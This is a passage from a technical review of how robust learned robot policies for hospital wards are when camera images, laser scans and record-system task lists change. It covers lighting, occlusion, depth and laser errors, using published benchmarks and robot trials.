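# Robustness of learned robot policies to changes in camera, laser and record inputs in hospital wards

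## Ward robots, learned policies and their inputs

A ward robot moves through the patient areas of a hospital and does practical work, such as carrying medicines or checking whether someone has fallen. Its software must turn sensor readings into movement. Engineers have traditionally written that step by hand, as a planner that computes a route on a map. The alternative is a learned policy, a neural network that takes in the robot's inputs and outputs its next action. In deep reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. In imitation learning, it copies the recorded actions of a person or another controller.

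A learned policy is trained on a particular set of inputs, and the inputs on a working ward will differ from them over time. For example, night staff may dim the lights, someone may park a linen trolley in front of the laser scanner, or a discharge order may arrive an hour late. A policy is robust to the extent that it keeps doing its task when its inputs change in such ways.

### What robots do on wards, and what steers them

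In *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 199 reports on nursing robots published up to 2023, nearly half of them Chinese patents. Most of the robots were still designs, and only 15.6% were in use. The most common purpose was helping to transfer patients (68 reports), ahead of delivery (45) and ward rounds (18).

Most healthcare robots do a single job. Kim, Windle and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)*, list Moxi, TUG, HOSPI and Relay for delivery; UVD Robots and LightStrike for disinfecting rooms with ultraviolet light; and RoNA and RIBA for lifting patients. They write that developers fix the behaviour of such machines in advance, but this does not establish whether a planner or a learned policy moves the disinfection and lifting robots.

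According to Machine Design's *Robots making rounds*, an older article, engineers map the hospital before a TUG delivery robot arrives. The robot's computer plans routes on the stored map, and the robot stops when infrared or ultrasonic sensors detect something in the way. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a Chinese hospital whose robots carry infusions to the wards along preprogrammed routes. Two newer specimen delivery robots at Zhejiang Hospital combine a laser scanner with a stereo depth camera. 吕 (2026), in *单台年跑2700公里、自己乘梯刷门禁 这对“医院劳模”杭州造*, repeats the manufacturer's claim that they can still locate themselves after half of the surroundings have changed, but gives no test data.

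Gebellí and Ros (2025), in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, ran a patrol robot for two months on a Spanish ward for elderly orthopaedic patients. The robot navigated with the standard software of ROS, a widely used robotics toolkit. It used a laser scanner to find its position and a depth camera to help detect carts and trolleys that the laser alone could misread or miss. It used a neural network only for perception, so it had no learned policy. The network located hips and shoulders in thermal and colour images, and a hand-written rule then labelled the person as fallen, standing or not at risk.

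Conventional steering is not a trouble-free baseline either. Gebellí and Ros logged 225 navigation alarms in 328 hours of robot patrols, about one every hour and a half. In each case, the robot could not free itself and staff had to clear the way. All 14 fall alarms were false. Three patients did fall, but each time the robot was idle or in another room.

The clearest commercial move towards learning is Moxi, a delivery robot with an arm. In October 2025 its maker, Diligent Robotics (2025), was still developing a single model for both navigation and manipulation. By August 2026 Diligent Robotics (2026) had begun to install Moxi 2.0 in US hospitals with what it calls a World Model, trained on data from its own fleet. AWS, the Amazon cloud business that hosts the training, describes imitation learning and a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written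 instruction and outputs robot actions. AWS also reports 1.3 million deliveries in 25 hospitals, but this is weak evidence about learned driving because the company had already passed 1.25 million in October 2025, before the new model shipped. The announcements do not specify which movements the learned model controls or give success rates for poor light or blocked sensors. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* similarly found that evidence on mobile robots in hospital laboratories was sparse and often came from pilots or vendors.

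Reinforcement learning for ward navigation is mostly done in simulation. *Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* reports tests in a virtual ward with beds, curtains and computer-generated pedestrians, but no measurements from real patients or staff. According to NVIDIA's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, Foxconn developed its nursing robot Nurabot in virtual copies of hospitals, though the "training" it mentions could equally refer to perception software or a policy. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Screens to Scenes* that simulators often reproduce real surroundings inaccurately.

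In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe rule-based systems as transparent and predictable but inflexible in unstructured places, and say reinforcement learning adapts better under uncertainty. Kim, Windle and colleagues favoured predictability, and rejected a learned end-to-end policy as a black box that people cannot easily inspect, debug or adapt to a particular situation. In their robot, a vision-language model decides which tool to call next, but conventional software drives the robot and plans the arm's motion.

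### The January 2026 patient-care robot

Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2026), in *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation*, made the same choice for a robot that is meant to patrol wards at quiet hours and find patients who have fallen or have a high fever. It drives with an enhanced version of D* Lite, a planner that searches for a route on a grid map of the floor. When an obstacle appears, D* Lite saves time by updating only the affected part of the route. The enhanced version also penalizes passing close to obstacles and turning. The team says it chose this planner for safety, because on a ward it preferred a verified algorithm to the latest untested ones.

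Doors were the main difficulty because the robot is 760 mm wide and a standard hospital door is about 900 mm, which leaves roughly 70 mm on each side. On the original map, the robot made ten runs over each of three sections of the test route and succeeded 60%, 40% and 60% of the time, with any collision counted as a failure. The team then marked unneeded floor space on the map as blocked, which forced the planner to choose simpler paths through the middle of narrow gaps. Success rates rose by 31.67%, 36.67% and 30%. If those are percentage points, which fits 60 runs per section, the new rates were about 92%, 77% and 90%.

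The tests did not include moving people. Kim, Hyun and colleagues argue that the robot will work when few people are about, and that it can treat slow walkers as fixed obstacles. This assumption is questionable for a robot meant to find patients in trouble at night, since it is likely to meet unsteady patients on their way to the toilet.

Darkness had no effect on the laser scanner, as expected for a sensor that measures distance with its own light. The paper reports this observation without figures. It applies only to the laser, because the robot did not use its camera for driving. Glass did cause errors, because the beam passed through it and some glazed areas showed up as open space.

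### What healthcare robots sense

Most healthcare robots depend on cameras far more than this one does. Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, systematically reviewed 17 studies of robots that use AI to perceive and act. Sixteen used colour cameras, 11 used depth sensing, 12 measured force or torque, and seven used physiological signals such as muscle activity or vital signs. Only three of the 17 studies were about hospital logistics, so the counts describe surgical and rehabilitation robots at least as much as ward vehicles.

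Mir and colleagues found two gaps in that literature that are relevant to robustness. Researchers had mainly validated perception under controlled conditions and had done little testing in variable clinical surroundings. They also had not systematically evaluated how robots connect to hospital information systems, which supply orders and room assignments.

### State, observation, action, reward, policy

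A delivery robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the bedside might have a camera, a laser scanner near the floor, and a task list that comes from the hospital's record system. Such a task list is realistic. In WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’*, Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, says a discharge order for room 402 should trigger jobs for the company's Moxi robot without a nurse having to call it.

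The *state* is everything about the ward that matters to the job at a given moment, including where the robot is and how fast it is moving, where each person and trolley is, whether the door is shut, and which patient is really in which bed. The robot never has the full state. It has an *observation*, which here consists of one camera image, one sweep of laser distances and the current task list. Each of these three kinds of input is a *modality*. The *action* is what the robot does next, for instance moving at a certain forward speed and turning rate for the next tenth of a second. The *policy*, usually written π, is the function that maps observations to actions.

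The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to what happens. Say +100 for reaching the right bed, −1 for every second on the way and −1,000 for hitting someone. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a delivery one minute away is 600 steps off. With γ = 0.99, the reward for that delivery shrinks to about 0.2% of its full value, so training barely rewards the robot for setting out. With γ = 0.999, it keeps about 55%.

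The E stands for an average over the random events in training, such as where people walk and how the sensor readings flicker. If the simulated ward was always well lit, the formula does not favour a policy that also copes in the dark. An average can also hide rare disasters. A collision with a 1,000-point penalty that happens once in 10,000 trips lowers the expected total by at most a tenth of a point, less than the penalty for one second's delay.

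Imitation learning trains the network to bring its actions closer to the recorded ones, and it needs no reward.

### Why the robot needs memory

If a patient with a walking frame steps behind a linen trolley, the camera shows only the trolley, as it would if nobody were there. A policy that uses only the current observation has to treat the two situations alike, so it will either slow down for every trolley or drive past this one at full speed. A policy that also has a record of the last few seconds can distinguish them, because the record shows the patient stepping behind the trolley.

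The formal name for this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process. The ideal memory in it is a *belief*, b, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After each action a and new observation o, the belief changes as follows:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts where things are now from where they probably were and what the robot did. The factor in front of it corrects the prediction according to how well each possible state s′ would explain the new observation. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one.

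Conventional robots do this for their own position. The robot of Kim, Hyun and colleagues uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about where the robot is, shifts each one according to how far the wheels have turned, and drops those that fit the laser scan badly. A learned policy seldom computes a belief explicitly. Designers either feed it the last several observations at once or use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next. However, a bad observation can remain in that summary after the sensor has recovered.

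### Four kinds of input change

Inputs can go wrong in ways that look alike in a single reading and call for quite different remedies.

| Kind of change | Camera | Laser scanner | Task list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Grain in a dim image | Distances that jitter slightly | An occasional typing error |
| Lasting input shift | Night lighting | A new glass partition | A new room-numbering scheme |
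| Missing input | A loose cable | A scanner that stops turning | A network failure |
| Deliberate tampering | A misleading pattern stuck to a wall | False light pulses aimed at the sensor | A forged order |

Random noise scatters readings around the right value, and averaging reduces that scatter. If the errors are independent, the mean of nine readings has a third of the scatter of a single reading. An input shift is a lasting difference between the inputs in training and those in use. Averaging does not correct it, because every reading is off in the same direction. For example, averaging nine images of a dark corridor produces another dark image.

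When an input goes missing, the software usually has to substitute other data, which may look real. An empty task list can mean either that there is no work or that the connection is down. Input can also be partly missing because of occlusion, where an object blocks a sensor's view of something that matters. A camera image may arrive on time but not show the patient behind a trolley.

An attacker who tampers with an input picks the change that does the most harm. A policy may do well on average under a thousand random disturbances and still fail under one chosen disturbance of the same size, so good results in tests with random noise are weak evidence that a policy can withstand attacks. A *perturbation* is any change to a single observation, whether it comes from chance, nature or an attacker.

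### How errors build up in closed loop

A robot works in closed loop, meaning that each action helps determine what it senses next. By contrast, a program that labels X-rays can get one image wrong without affecting the next. If the delivery robot turns a few degrees too far while approaching a door in dim light, its camera may end up pointing at a bed curtain half a metre away, a view that rarely occurred in training. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and may lead to a view even less like those in training.

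Suppose a policy makes a wrong move with probability ε at each step while its inputs look familiar. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, a trip of T steps would contain εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that every later move is also wrong, and the expected total is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. For a one-minute trip of 600 steps with ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is 0.6 if they don't affect later steps. The worst case, computed exactly, gives about 149 mistakes, or a quarter of the steps.

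Real policies usually do better than that, since robots recover from many small slips, but how well they recover depends on the training. Imitation learning is vulnerable because a skilled demonstrator rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. Wu and colleagues mention DAgger as one remedy. In DAgger, the learner controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and those examples are added to the training data. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the policy experiences the consequences of its own mistakes throughout training, though only those the simulator can produce. For example, a policy trained in a simulated ward without dim corridors has had no practice at recovering in one.

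Errors accumulate in planners too. Kim, Hyun and colleagues cite gradually accumulating position error as a cause of collisions in narrow doorways. When Gebellí and Ros's patrol robot got completely lost, someone had to guide it back to its charging station, where it could work out its position again. Errors can also feed back through the records. If a robot leaves a medicine in the wrong room and logs the job as done, it changes the task list that its next instruction will come from.

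## Camera images under changed light or a blocked view

The patient-care robot of January 2026 drove by laser, so darkness did not affect it. A policy that steers by camera lacks this protection. The camera turns light into numbers, an encoder condenses them into features, and the remaining network layers turn the features into an action. Night lighting, glare and dirt affect different stages of this process.

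### From lens to action

For one spot on a surface, the number that the camera records is roughly

pixel value = min(255, g · t · E · R)

Here E is the light falling on the spot, R is the share of it that the surface reflects towards the lens, t is the exposure time, and g accounts for the lens and electronic amplification. The cap of 255 is the largest value in a common image format. A grey trolley differs from the pale floor behind it in R, but the policy receives only the product.

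When night staff dim the lights, the camera's automatic exposure compensates by lengthening the exposure and amplifying the signal more. The longer exposure adds motion blur, and the amplification adds grain. Suppose the camera sees 60 degrees of the ward in an image 224 pixels wide, and the robot turns at 45 degrees a second. The scene moves by a third of a pixel during a daytime exposure of 1/500 of a second, but by about eight pixels during an exposure of 1/20 of a second, which can blur the pole of a drip stand into the wall.

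Automatic exposure adjusts the image toward a medium average brightness, so a bright window makes it shorten the exposure time t. A person standing in front of the window then appears almost black. The window itself reaches the maximum pixel value, and no later processing can recover detail there.

The camera then applies white balance, which multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that grey surfaces look grey. Simple versions assume that the colours in a scene average out to grey, so a blue bed curtain that fills most of the view can turn a white sheet yellowish. Amber night lamps can also leave a colour cast.

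Shadows and wet floors alter the scene itself. A shadow reduces the light on one side of a line, creating an edge where there is no object. A wet floor reflects the ceiling lamps as bright patches that shift as the robot moves. A smear on the lens, by contrast, stays in the same part of the image wherever the robot turns, and its edges are soft because it is far out of focus.

The first layer of a typical encoder consists of small filters that each compute a weighted sum over a patch of pixels, add a fixed offset, and pass the result on only if it is positive. Suppose the edge of a socket gives a filter a sum of 0.8, and the filter's offset is −0.5, so it passes on 0.3. If the pixel values halve, the sum drops to 0.4, the total becomes −0.1, and the filter passes on nothing. A person would still see the edge, but the later layers no longer receive it. Many networks rescale their internal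 values, which helps when brightness changes evenly, but much less when a highlight or shadow covers part of the image.

Training in one room does not penalize a network for depending on that room's light. Under a fixed lamp, the shadow beneath a gripper may shrink as the gripper descends, so the shadow's size is a good measure of the gripper's height. A policy that relies on the shadow earns as much reward in training as one that relies on the shape of the objects. If someone then moves the lamp, the shadow's size indicates the wrong height in every frame.

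### A reinforcement-learning policy under changed light

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *RoHIL*, measured the effect on a real robot arm in a laboratory. They started from HIL-SERL, an existing method of reinforcement learning with human help. A person first records 20 or 30 demonstrations. The arm then practises the real task, with the person taking over when it goes wrong, and the policy learns from both its own attempts and the corrections. The policy's inputs were images from a camera on the arm's wrist and readings of the arm's position.

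Such policies reach near-perfect success in the light they were trained in. The team then changed the lighting in steps, from 0 to 100% deviation from the original, with spotlights and window light among the ten conditions. The scale is their own, and they do not convert it into lux. The main comparison is at 60%, with 60 runs behind each success rate:

| Task | HIL-SERL, unrepaired | IBRL | RoHIL, repaired |
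|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 0.43 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a USB plug | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Wiping a table | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Switching a circuit breaker | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

IBRL, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, was the strongest alternative overall. Three imitation-learning methods trained on the same data scored between 0.07 and 0.40, so the weakness also appears outside reinforcement learning. On the USB task, the plug and socket had not changed, and the team attributes the unrepaired policy's failures to glare on the gripper's jaws.

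### Repairing the policy with relit recordings

The repair uses only the recordings from the first training, so the arm doesn't have to practise again. It has three parts.

First, a video-generating model called DiffusionRenderer relights each recorded sequence to match the lighting in a separate panoramic image. The team made four relit versions of every sequence and kept the original as a fifth. They left the recorded actions and rewards unchanged, because lighting does not affect whether a plug went in. This works only if the model changes nothing except the light. If it moved the rim of the socket by a millimetre, the recorded action would no longer match the image. Several other relighting programs proved unreliable on such indoor scenes. Relighting 8,000 steps from one camera took 6.8 hours.

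Second, the team controlled the mix of original and relit images. Each training step uses a batch of 256 recorded moments. Half come from the reinforcement-learning pool, which is 75% original-light attempts by the policy and 25% relit material. The other half are human demonstrations, both original and relit. If the demonstrations are sampled uniformly, four-fifths of those drawn are relit, and original-light images make up a little under half of the whole batch.

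The old attempts matter because they include failures. HIL-SERL trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward Q of taking action a after observation o. Leaving aside a bonus for varied behaviour, training pushes the estimate towards

Q(o, a) = r + γ Q(o′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. Without examples of attempts that went wrong in the original light, little holds down the estimates for bad actions there, and the policy drifts towards actions that the critic overrates.

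Third, two penalties tie the network to a frozen copy of the old one:

0.2 ρ ‖φ(o) − φ₀(o)‖² and 0.1 ρ ‖μ(o) − μ₀(o)‖²

φ(o) is the set of features that the encoder produces, μ(o) is the centre of the range of actions from which the policy chooses, and the subscript 0 marks the frozen copy. The factor ρ falls from 1 to 0.33 during training, so these anchors loosen over time. The team computed them only on demonstrations, since anchoring to failed attempts would have taught the policy to repeat them.

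Some of the demonstrations are relit, and as the formulas are written, the frozen copy receives the same relit images. On those images, the anchor penalties pull the policy being trained towards the outputs of a policy that often fails in changed light. The small weights on the penalties presumably limit the harm, but the paper does not test anchors applied only to demonstrations in the original light.

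Zhang and colleagues removed the parts in turn on the USB task, with 30 runs behind each figure:

| What the retraining included | Original light | Changed light |
|---|---|---|
| Relit images, without the 75% mix or anchors | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Both anchors, without the mix | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The mix, without anchors | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| The mix and the feature anchor | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| The mix and the action anchor | 1.00 | 0.80 |
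| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With relighting alone, the policy scored 0.57 in changed light, close to the unrepaired policy's 0.50, and lost most of its skill in the original light. The mix restored much of that skill. Adding the feature anchor produced most of the gain in changed light but somewhat reduced performance in the original light, and the action anchor made up for that loss.

The perfect scores probably overstate performance slightly, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 75% share from 21 candidate values on this same task. Success on it also peaked at 15,000 training steps, the number they used throughout. The same settings worked on the other three tasks, which is more persuasive evidence.

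A hospital could in principle record a robot by day and relight the recordings to look like night. However, the paper does not describe adding the grain and motion blur that a real camera produces in dim light, so the relit images may look cleaner than real night images. The arm also worked at a fixed bench, in runs of at most 250 steps, and the method does not address a camera that has moved.

An imitation policy did well in a much smaller lighting test. In *HoMMI*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels from recordings of people who held instrumented grippers and wore a camera on a cap. In the laundry task, the robot picks up a cloth with both hands, looks for a bin, drives over and drops the cloth in. It succeeded in all four runs at each of 4,300, 3,370 and 1,840 lux, and in three of four at 810 lux. The one failure could easily be chance. But even 810 lux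 is brighter than a typical office, which has about 500, and far brighter than a ward at night, so the test gives some reassurance about daytime variation but doesn't show how the policy would perform under dimmed lights.

### Light and camera position in simulated benchmarks

Simulation allows many more runs. Most of the recent visual benchmarks build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single arm, and nearly all the policies they test are VLAs trained by imitation. None of these benchmarks involves driving a robot down a corridor, so they help identify which visual changes are dangerous but can't show how often a ward robot would fail.

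In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs, changing one factor at a time. They varied the light's colour and direction, the highlights on surfaces, and whether objects cast shadows. They also varied the camera's distance, position and angle. Changing the light lowered success by an average of about 30 percentage points across the ten models, moving the camera lowered it by 62, and starting the arm in a different pose lowered it by 60.

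The averages combine very different results. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, fell from 97.1% to 85.8% under changed light and to 59.7% with a moved camera. A version without the wrist camera fell to 68.2% under changed light and 16.8% with a moved camera. RIPT-VLA, which was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation, scored almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT, with 87.9% under changed light and 58.3% with a moved camera. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning trains a policy only in conditions the simulator produces.

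Fei and colleagues credit the wrist camera for the models' resistance to changes in light. When they blacked out the main camera and kept the wrist view, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera is close to the objects, and its view changes less when a lamp moves. But in the RoHIL experiments, which used only a wrist camera, glare on the gripper still made the policy fail, so it is risky to rely on the wrist view with real cameras. The simulated light changes do not include automatic exposure or light scattered inside a lens.

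Newer models still perform much better under changed light than with a moved camera. On the same benchmark, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% under changed light and 69.7% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 86.8% and 60.9%, and about 76% for its best competitor with a moved camera. For a ward robot, a bed rail that knocks the camera several degrees out of line may therefore be a bigger danger than a replaced lamp. Such a shift is also easier to prevent, with a solid mount and regular calibration checks.

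The timing of a camera change affects how often a policy succeeds. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies with changes made either before or during a run. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera differed from the start and in 60.8% when it changed partway through. This gap may be partly because, in the runs with a later change, the arm had already done some of the work under the familiar view.

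Retraining the VLA π0.5 with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks raised its success with altered cameras only from 8.1% to 20.8%, although its success with obstacles in the path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied recordings, which raised its success with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. Their training and test scenes varied in the same ways, so this result does not show how the model would handle kinds of change that were not in its training data.

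The most detailed figures on image quality come from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, who ran seven VLAs through 22 perturbations at three strengths. These are the success rates of π0.5, in per cent, with 200 runs behind each figure:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene brighter or darker | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.5 |
| Shadows and dimmer light | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
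| Splash over 5%, 17% or 36% of the image | 70.5 | 66.0 | 53.5 |
| Solid patch over 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Camera moved and turned by up to 5°, 10° or 15° | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| Motion blur over 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |

π0.5 succeeded in 97% of runs without any perturbation. Its success rate was more than 20 points lower after even a slight change in brightness, but it also fell to 74.5% under light JPEG compression, which is almost invisible. Something in the perturbed set-up other than the perturbation itself apparently lowers the scores. Comparing the perturbed rows with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the 97%, and on that basis brightness and shadow did almost no harm.

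Night lighting can still cause failures through motion blur, because a real camera lengthens its exposure in a dim room, whereas a simulator can darken a scene without blurring it. The eight pixels of blur in the earlier example are close to the medium level in the table, if the images are of similar size, and that level halved the success rate. TBD-VLA, another of the seven models, was hardly affected by stronger blur, while UniVLA failed almost completely at the mildest level. Anyone choosing a policy for night work should test it on images from the actual camera, moving at working speed with the lights dimmed.

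Changes will often occur together on a ward. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one pair of changes reduced the success rates of five policies to between 9% and 13%, although each change alone had left them at about 70% or higher. Fei and colleagues also found that pairs of changes, including pairs with altered light, lowered performance more than their separate effects would predict. A policy that passes one test in dim light and another with a dirty lens may still fail when the two occur together.

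### A partly blocked view

Occlusion was the most harmful of the 22 perturbations Chen and colleagues tried. On average, the seven VLAs kept only 32.7% of their normal success when a solid patch covered part of the image. Simulated splashes of water, milk, coffee or juice, which look more like a dirty lens, reduced π0.5's success less than solid patches did at similar coverage.

What the patch covers seems to matter more than its size. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested three VLAs and three world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict future images. When the researchers masked the object the arm was supposed to pick up, the six policies succeeded in 81% to 93% of runs. When they masked the gripper or the points where it touched things, success ranged from 16% to 72%, and masking the gripper reduced success the most.

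The policies apparently succeeded so often with the target hidden because they had learned where it usually is and went there whether or not it was visible. In another test in the benchmark, the researchers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place. Even the best policy then succeeded in only 22% of runs, and the arm often touched only the wrong object. Fei and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved target objects. On a ward, staff move trolleys and patients change beds, so relying on a learned position instead of the camera image is unreliable, and it could be dangerous for a robot that hands over medicines.

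*LIBERO-VPro* also includes 200 runs on a real robot arm, ten for each combination of policy, task and condition. When the researchers hid the target from the main camera but left it visible to the wrist camera, π0.5 fell from ten successes to three on one task and from ten to none on the other. LaWAM, a world-action model, fell from eight to none on both. Ten runs is a small sample, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance. They also suggest that the tolerance of hidden objects seen in simulation may not carry over to real robots.

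Becker, Mossburger and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test of occlusion for deep reinforcement learning. In *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL*, they trained agents on seven simulated movement tasks while discs drifted slowly across the image. Agents given only the images failed to learn reasonable behaviour, with an average total reward of at most 200. Agents given only readings of their own joints did no better. The best method used both and reached about 750, compared with around 900 for the best methods on unblocked images.

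That method keeps a running summary of past observations and trains the summary to pick out the true next image from among other images. Summaries that lose information about a hidden object do badly at this, so training favours those that retain it. On the occlusion tasks, the method worked better than a variant that matched the summary to the current image, but the variant did better when a distracting video played in the background.

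These agents trained with the discs throughout, while the VLAs in the LIBERO tests first encountered their patches in use, so the two sets of results answer different questions. The agents' results show that a policy can largely learn to act with a blocked view if it has memory and a second kind of input. The VLA results suggest that ordinary training usually doesn't produce this ability by itself.

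### Depth images in place of colour

A depth image stores a distance at each pixel instead of a colour. The distance to a bed frame is the same by day and by night, so depth images in principle avoid much of the lighting problem. In one of Becker and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to open a cabinet drawer under varying light. Depth images effectively removed the variation, and several of the learning methods scored higher with them.

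Depth also makes a policy less dependent on the camera's position, because software can convert the measured points into positions relative to the gripper. Xu and colleagues relied on this conversion because their robot and the people who recorded its demonstrations differ in height. Their policy completed the laundry task in 90% of 20 runs, while a version that used plain colour images from the head camera never completed it. The colour version also had to copy the person's full head movements, some of which the robot's neck could not make, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

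Real depth cameras have errors of their own. A stereo camera compares two images taken a distance B apart and measures how far each point shifts between them. If the shift is d pixels and the focal length is f pixels, the distance is Z = fB/d. A small error δd in the shift then causes a distance error of about

δZ = Z² · δd / (fB)

The error in estimated distance grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length f of 600 pixels, a baseline B of 5 cm and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel, it is about 8 mm at one metre, 33 mm at two metres and 13 cm at four metres.

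Xu and colleagues tested their policy's tolerance for depth errors by adding random noise to the depth values in the laundry task. With a typical error of 0, 2 or 10 mm, the robot succeeded in nine of ten runs, but at 20 mm it succeeded in only five. Ten runs are too few to locate the threshold precisely, but the result suggests that a depth error of about 2 cm already impairs grasping. A robot that only has to steer around a bed could tolerate larger errors.

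Random noise is less harmful than the errors caused by glass and wet floors, because it partly averages out over neighbouring points and they do not. A stereo camera may match the reflections of ceiling lamps in a wet floor and place them well below the surface, and a policy could treat the result as a hole. Stereo cameras also find little to match on plain walls. They need visible light, so their depth estimates get worse in the dark along with the colour image. Depth cameras that project their own infrared light work in darkness, but strong sunlight from a window can overwhelm the signal.

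Depth images don't record colour, so a policy that relies on them alone cannot read a room number, distinguish two medicine boxes of the same size, or notice an indicator lamp. It may also miss a thin puddle or a flat sheet of paper on the floor. A curtain blocks a depth camera as completely as it blocks an ordinary one.

HoMMI's policy attaches the visual features of each image patch to the patch's measured position in space. Changed light can still alter the features, and a reflection can cause them to be attached to the wrong position.

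## Laser range errors and people out of sight

A laser scanner works in the dark, but some of its errors remove an obstacle from the scan completely. Even an error-free scan shows only the nearest surface in each direction, so it does not show a patient behind a curtain.

### From light pulse to list of distances

A scanning laser range finder sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times how long the reflection takes to come back. If the delay is Δt and c is the speed of light, the distance is

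d = c · Δt / 2

The division by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. A wall 2 m away returns the pulse after about 13 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds shifts the measured distance by 1.5 cm. A rotating mirror sends each pulse in a slightly different direction, so one turn produces a list of distances ordered by angle.

Designers usually shorten the list of laser distances before the policy receives it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visibility Limits*, trained a navigation policy by reinforcement learning on a scanner with 1,080 beams across 270 degrees. They divided the beams into 30 groups of 36 and gave the policy only the shortest distance in each group. If one beam in a group hits a drip stand at 1 m and the other 35 hit a wall at 5 m, the policy receives 1 m. The average, 4.9 m, would have hidden the stand. However,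 a single false short reading also sets the distance for its whole group, which covers nine degrees.

The network then received roughly the inverse of each distance, 1/d, which magnifies differences close to the robot. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 m alters the input by 0.33, while a change from 5.0 to 5.1 m alters it by only 0.004. The inverse magnifies range errors close to the robot in the same way.

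### A pole between two beams

Suppose a scanner has 360 beams of negligible width, one degree apart. At distance r, neighbouring beams are r × π/180 apart, which is 3.5 cm at 2 m, so an infusion pole 3 cm wide can stand between two of them. A pole in a random position does so about 14% of the time at 2 m and 57% of the time at 4 m. At least one beam always hits a pole closer than about 1.7 m.

Real beams have some width and spread with distance, so a beam that passes beside the pole may still clip its edge. The scanner may miss this weak reflection, or mix it with light from the wall behind and report a distance between the two, where there is nothing. As the robot moves, the beams sweep across the pole and some will hit it squarely, so a policy that receives several successive scans has a better chance of avoiding the pole than one that receives only the latest.

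A laser-guided policy can avoid thin objects when the beams are dense enough. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a real drone dodged wires 10 mm thick at speeds of up to 2 m/s.

### How readings go wrong

Random range noise is the mildest fault. An ordinary indoor scanner scatters by only a centimetre or a few around the true distance.

Dark surfaces can return too little light for the scanner to detect. For a matt surface wider than the beam, the returning light is proportional to the share the surface reflects and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The scanner's maximum range is therefore proportional to the square root of that share. A scanner that can detect a white wall (90% reflected) up to 12 m away can detect a black trolley (10% reflected) only up to 4 m away.

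Polished steel reflects a laser beam like a mirror, so most of the light goes off in another direction. Either no light returns to the scanner, or the beam bounces on to another object and returns by the same route. In the second case, the scanner places that object behind the steel, as if the steel were an opening.

Glass is worse because the error looks like a valid reading. A pane reflects only about 8% of the light that strikes it squarely, and it reflects that light like a mirror, so the scanner tends to detect the glass only where the beam meets it almost at a right angle. Elsewhere the beam passes through and the scanner measures the distance to the room behind. This is why the patient-care robot treated glazed areas as open space.

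Sunlight also contains infrared, so a low sun shining through a window onto the scanner adds a steady background signal that can hide weak reflections. Dark objects disappear first. Dirt on the scanner's own window can scatter the pulse straight back, which produces a very short distance reading, or weaken it so that distant objects disappear. As with a smeared camera lens, the fault stays in the same place in the scan when the robot turns, so software can find it by comparing scans over time.

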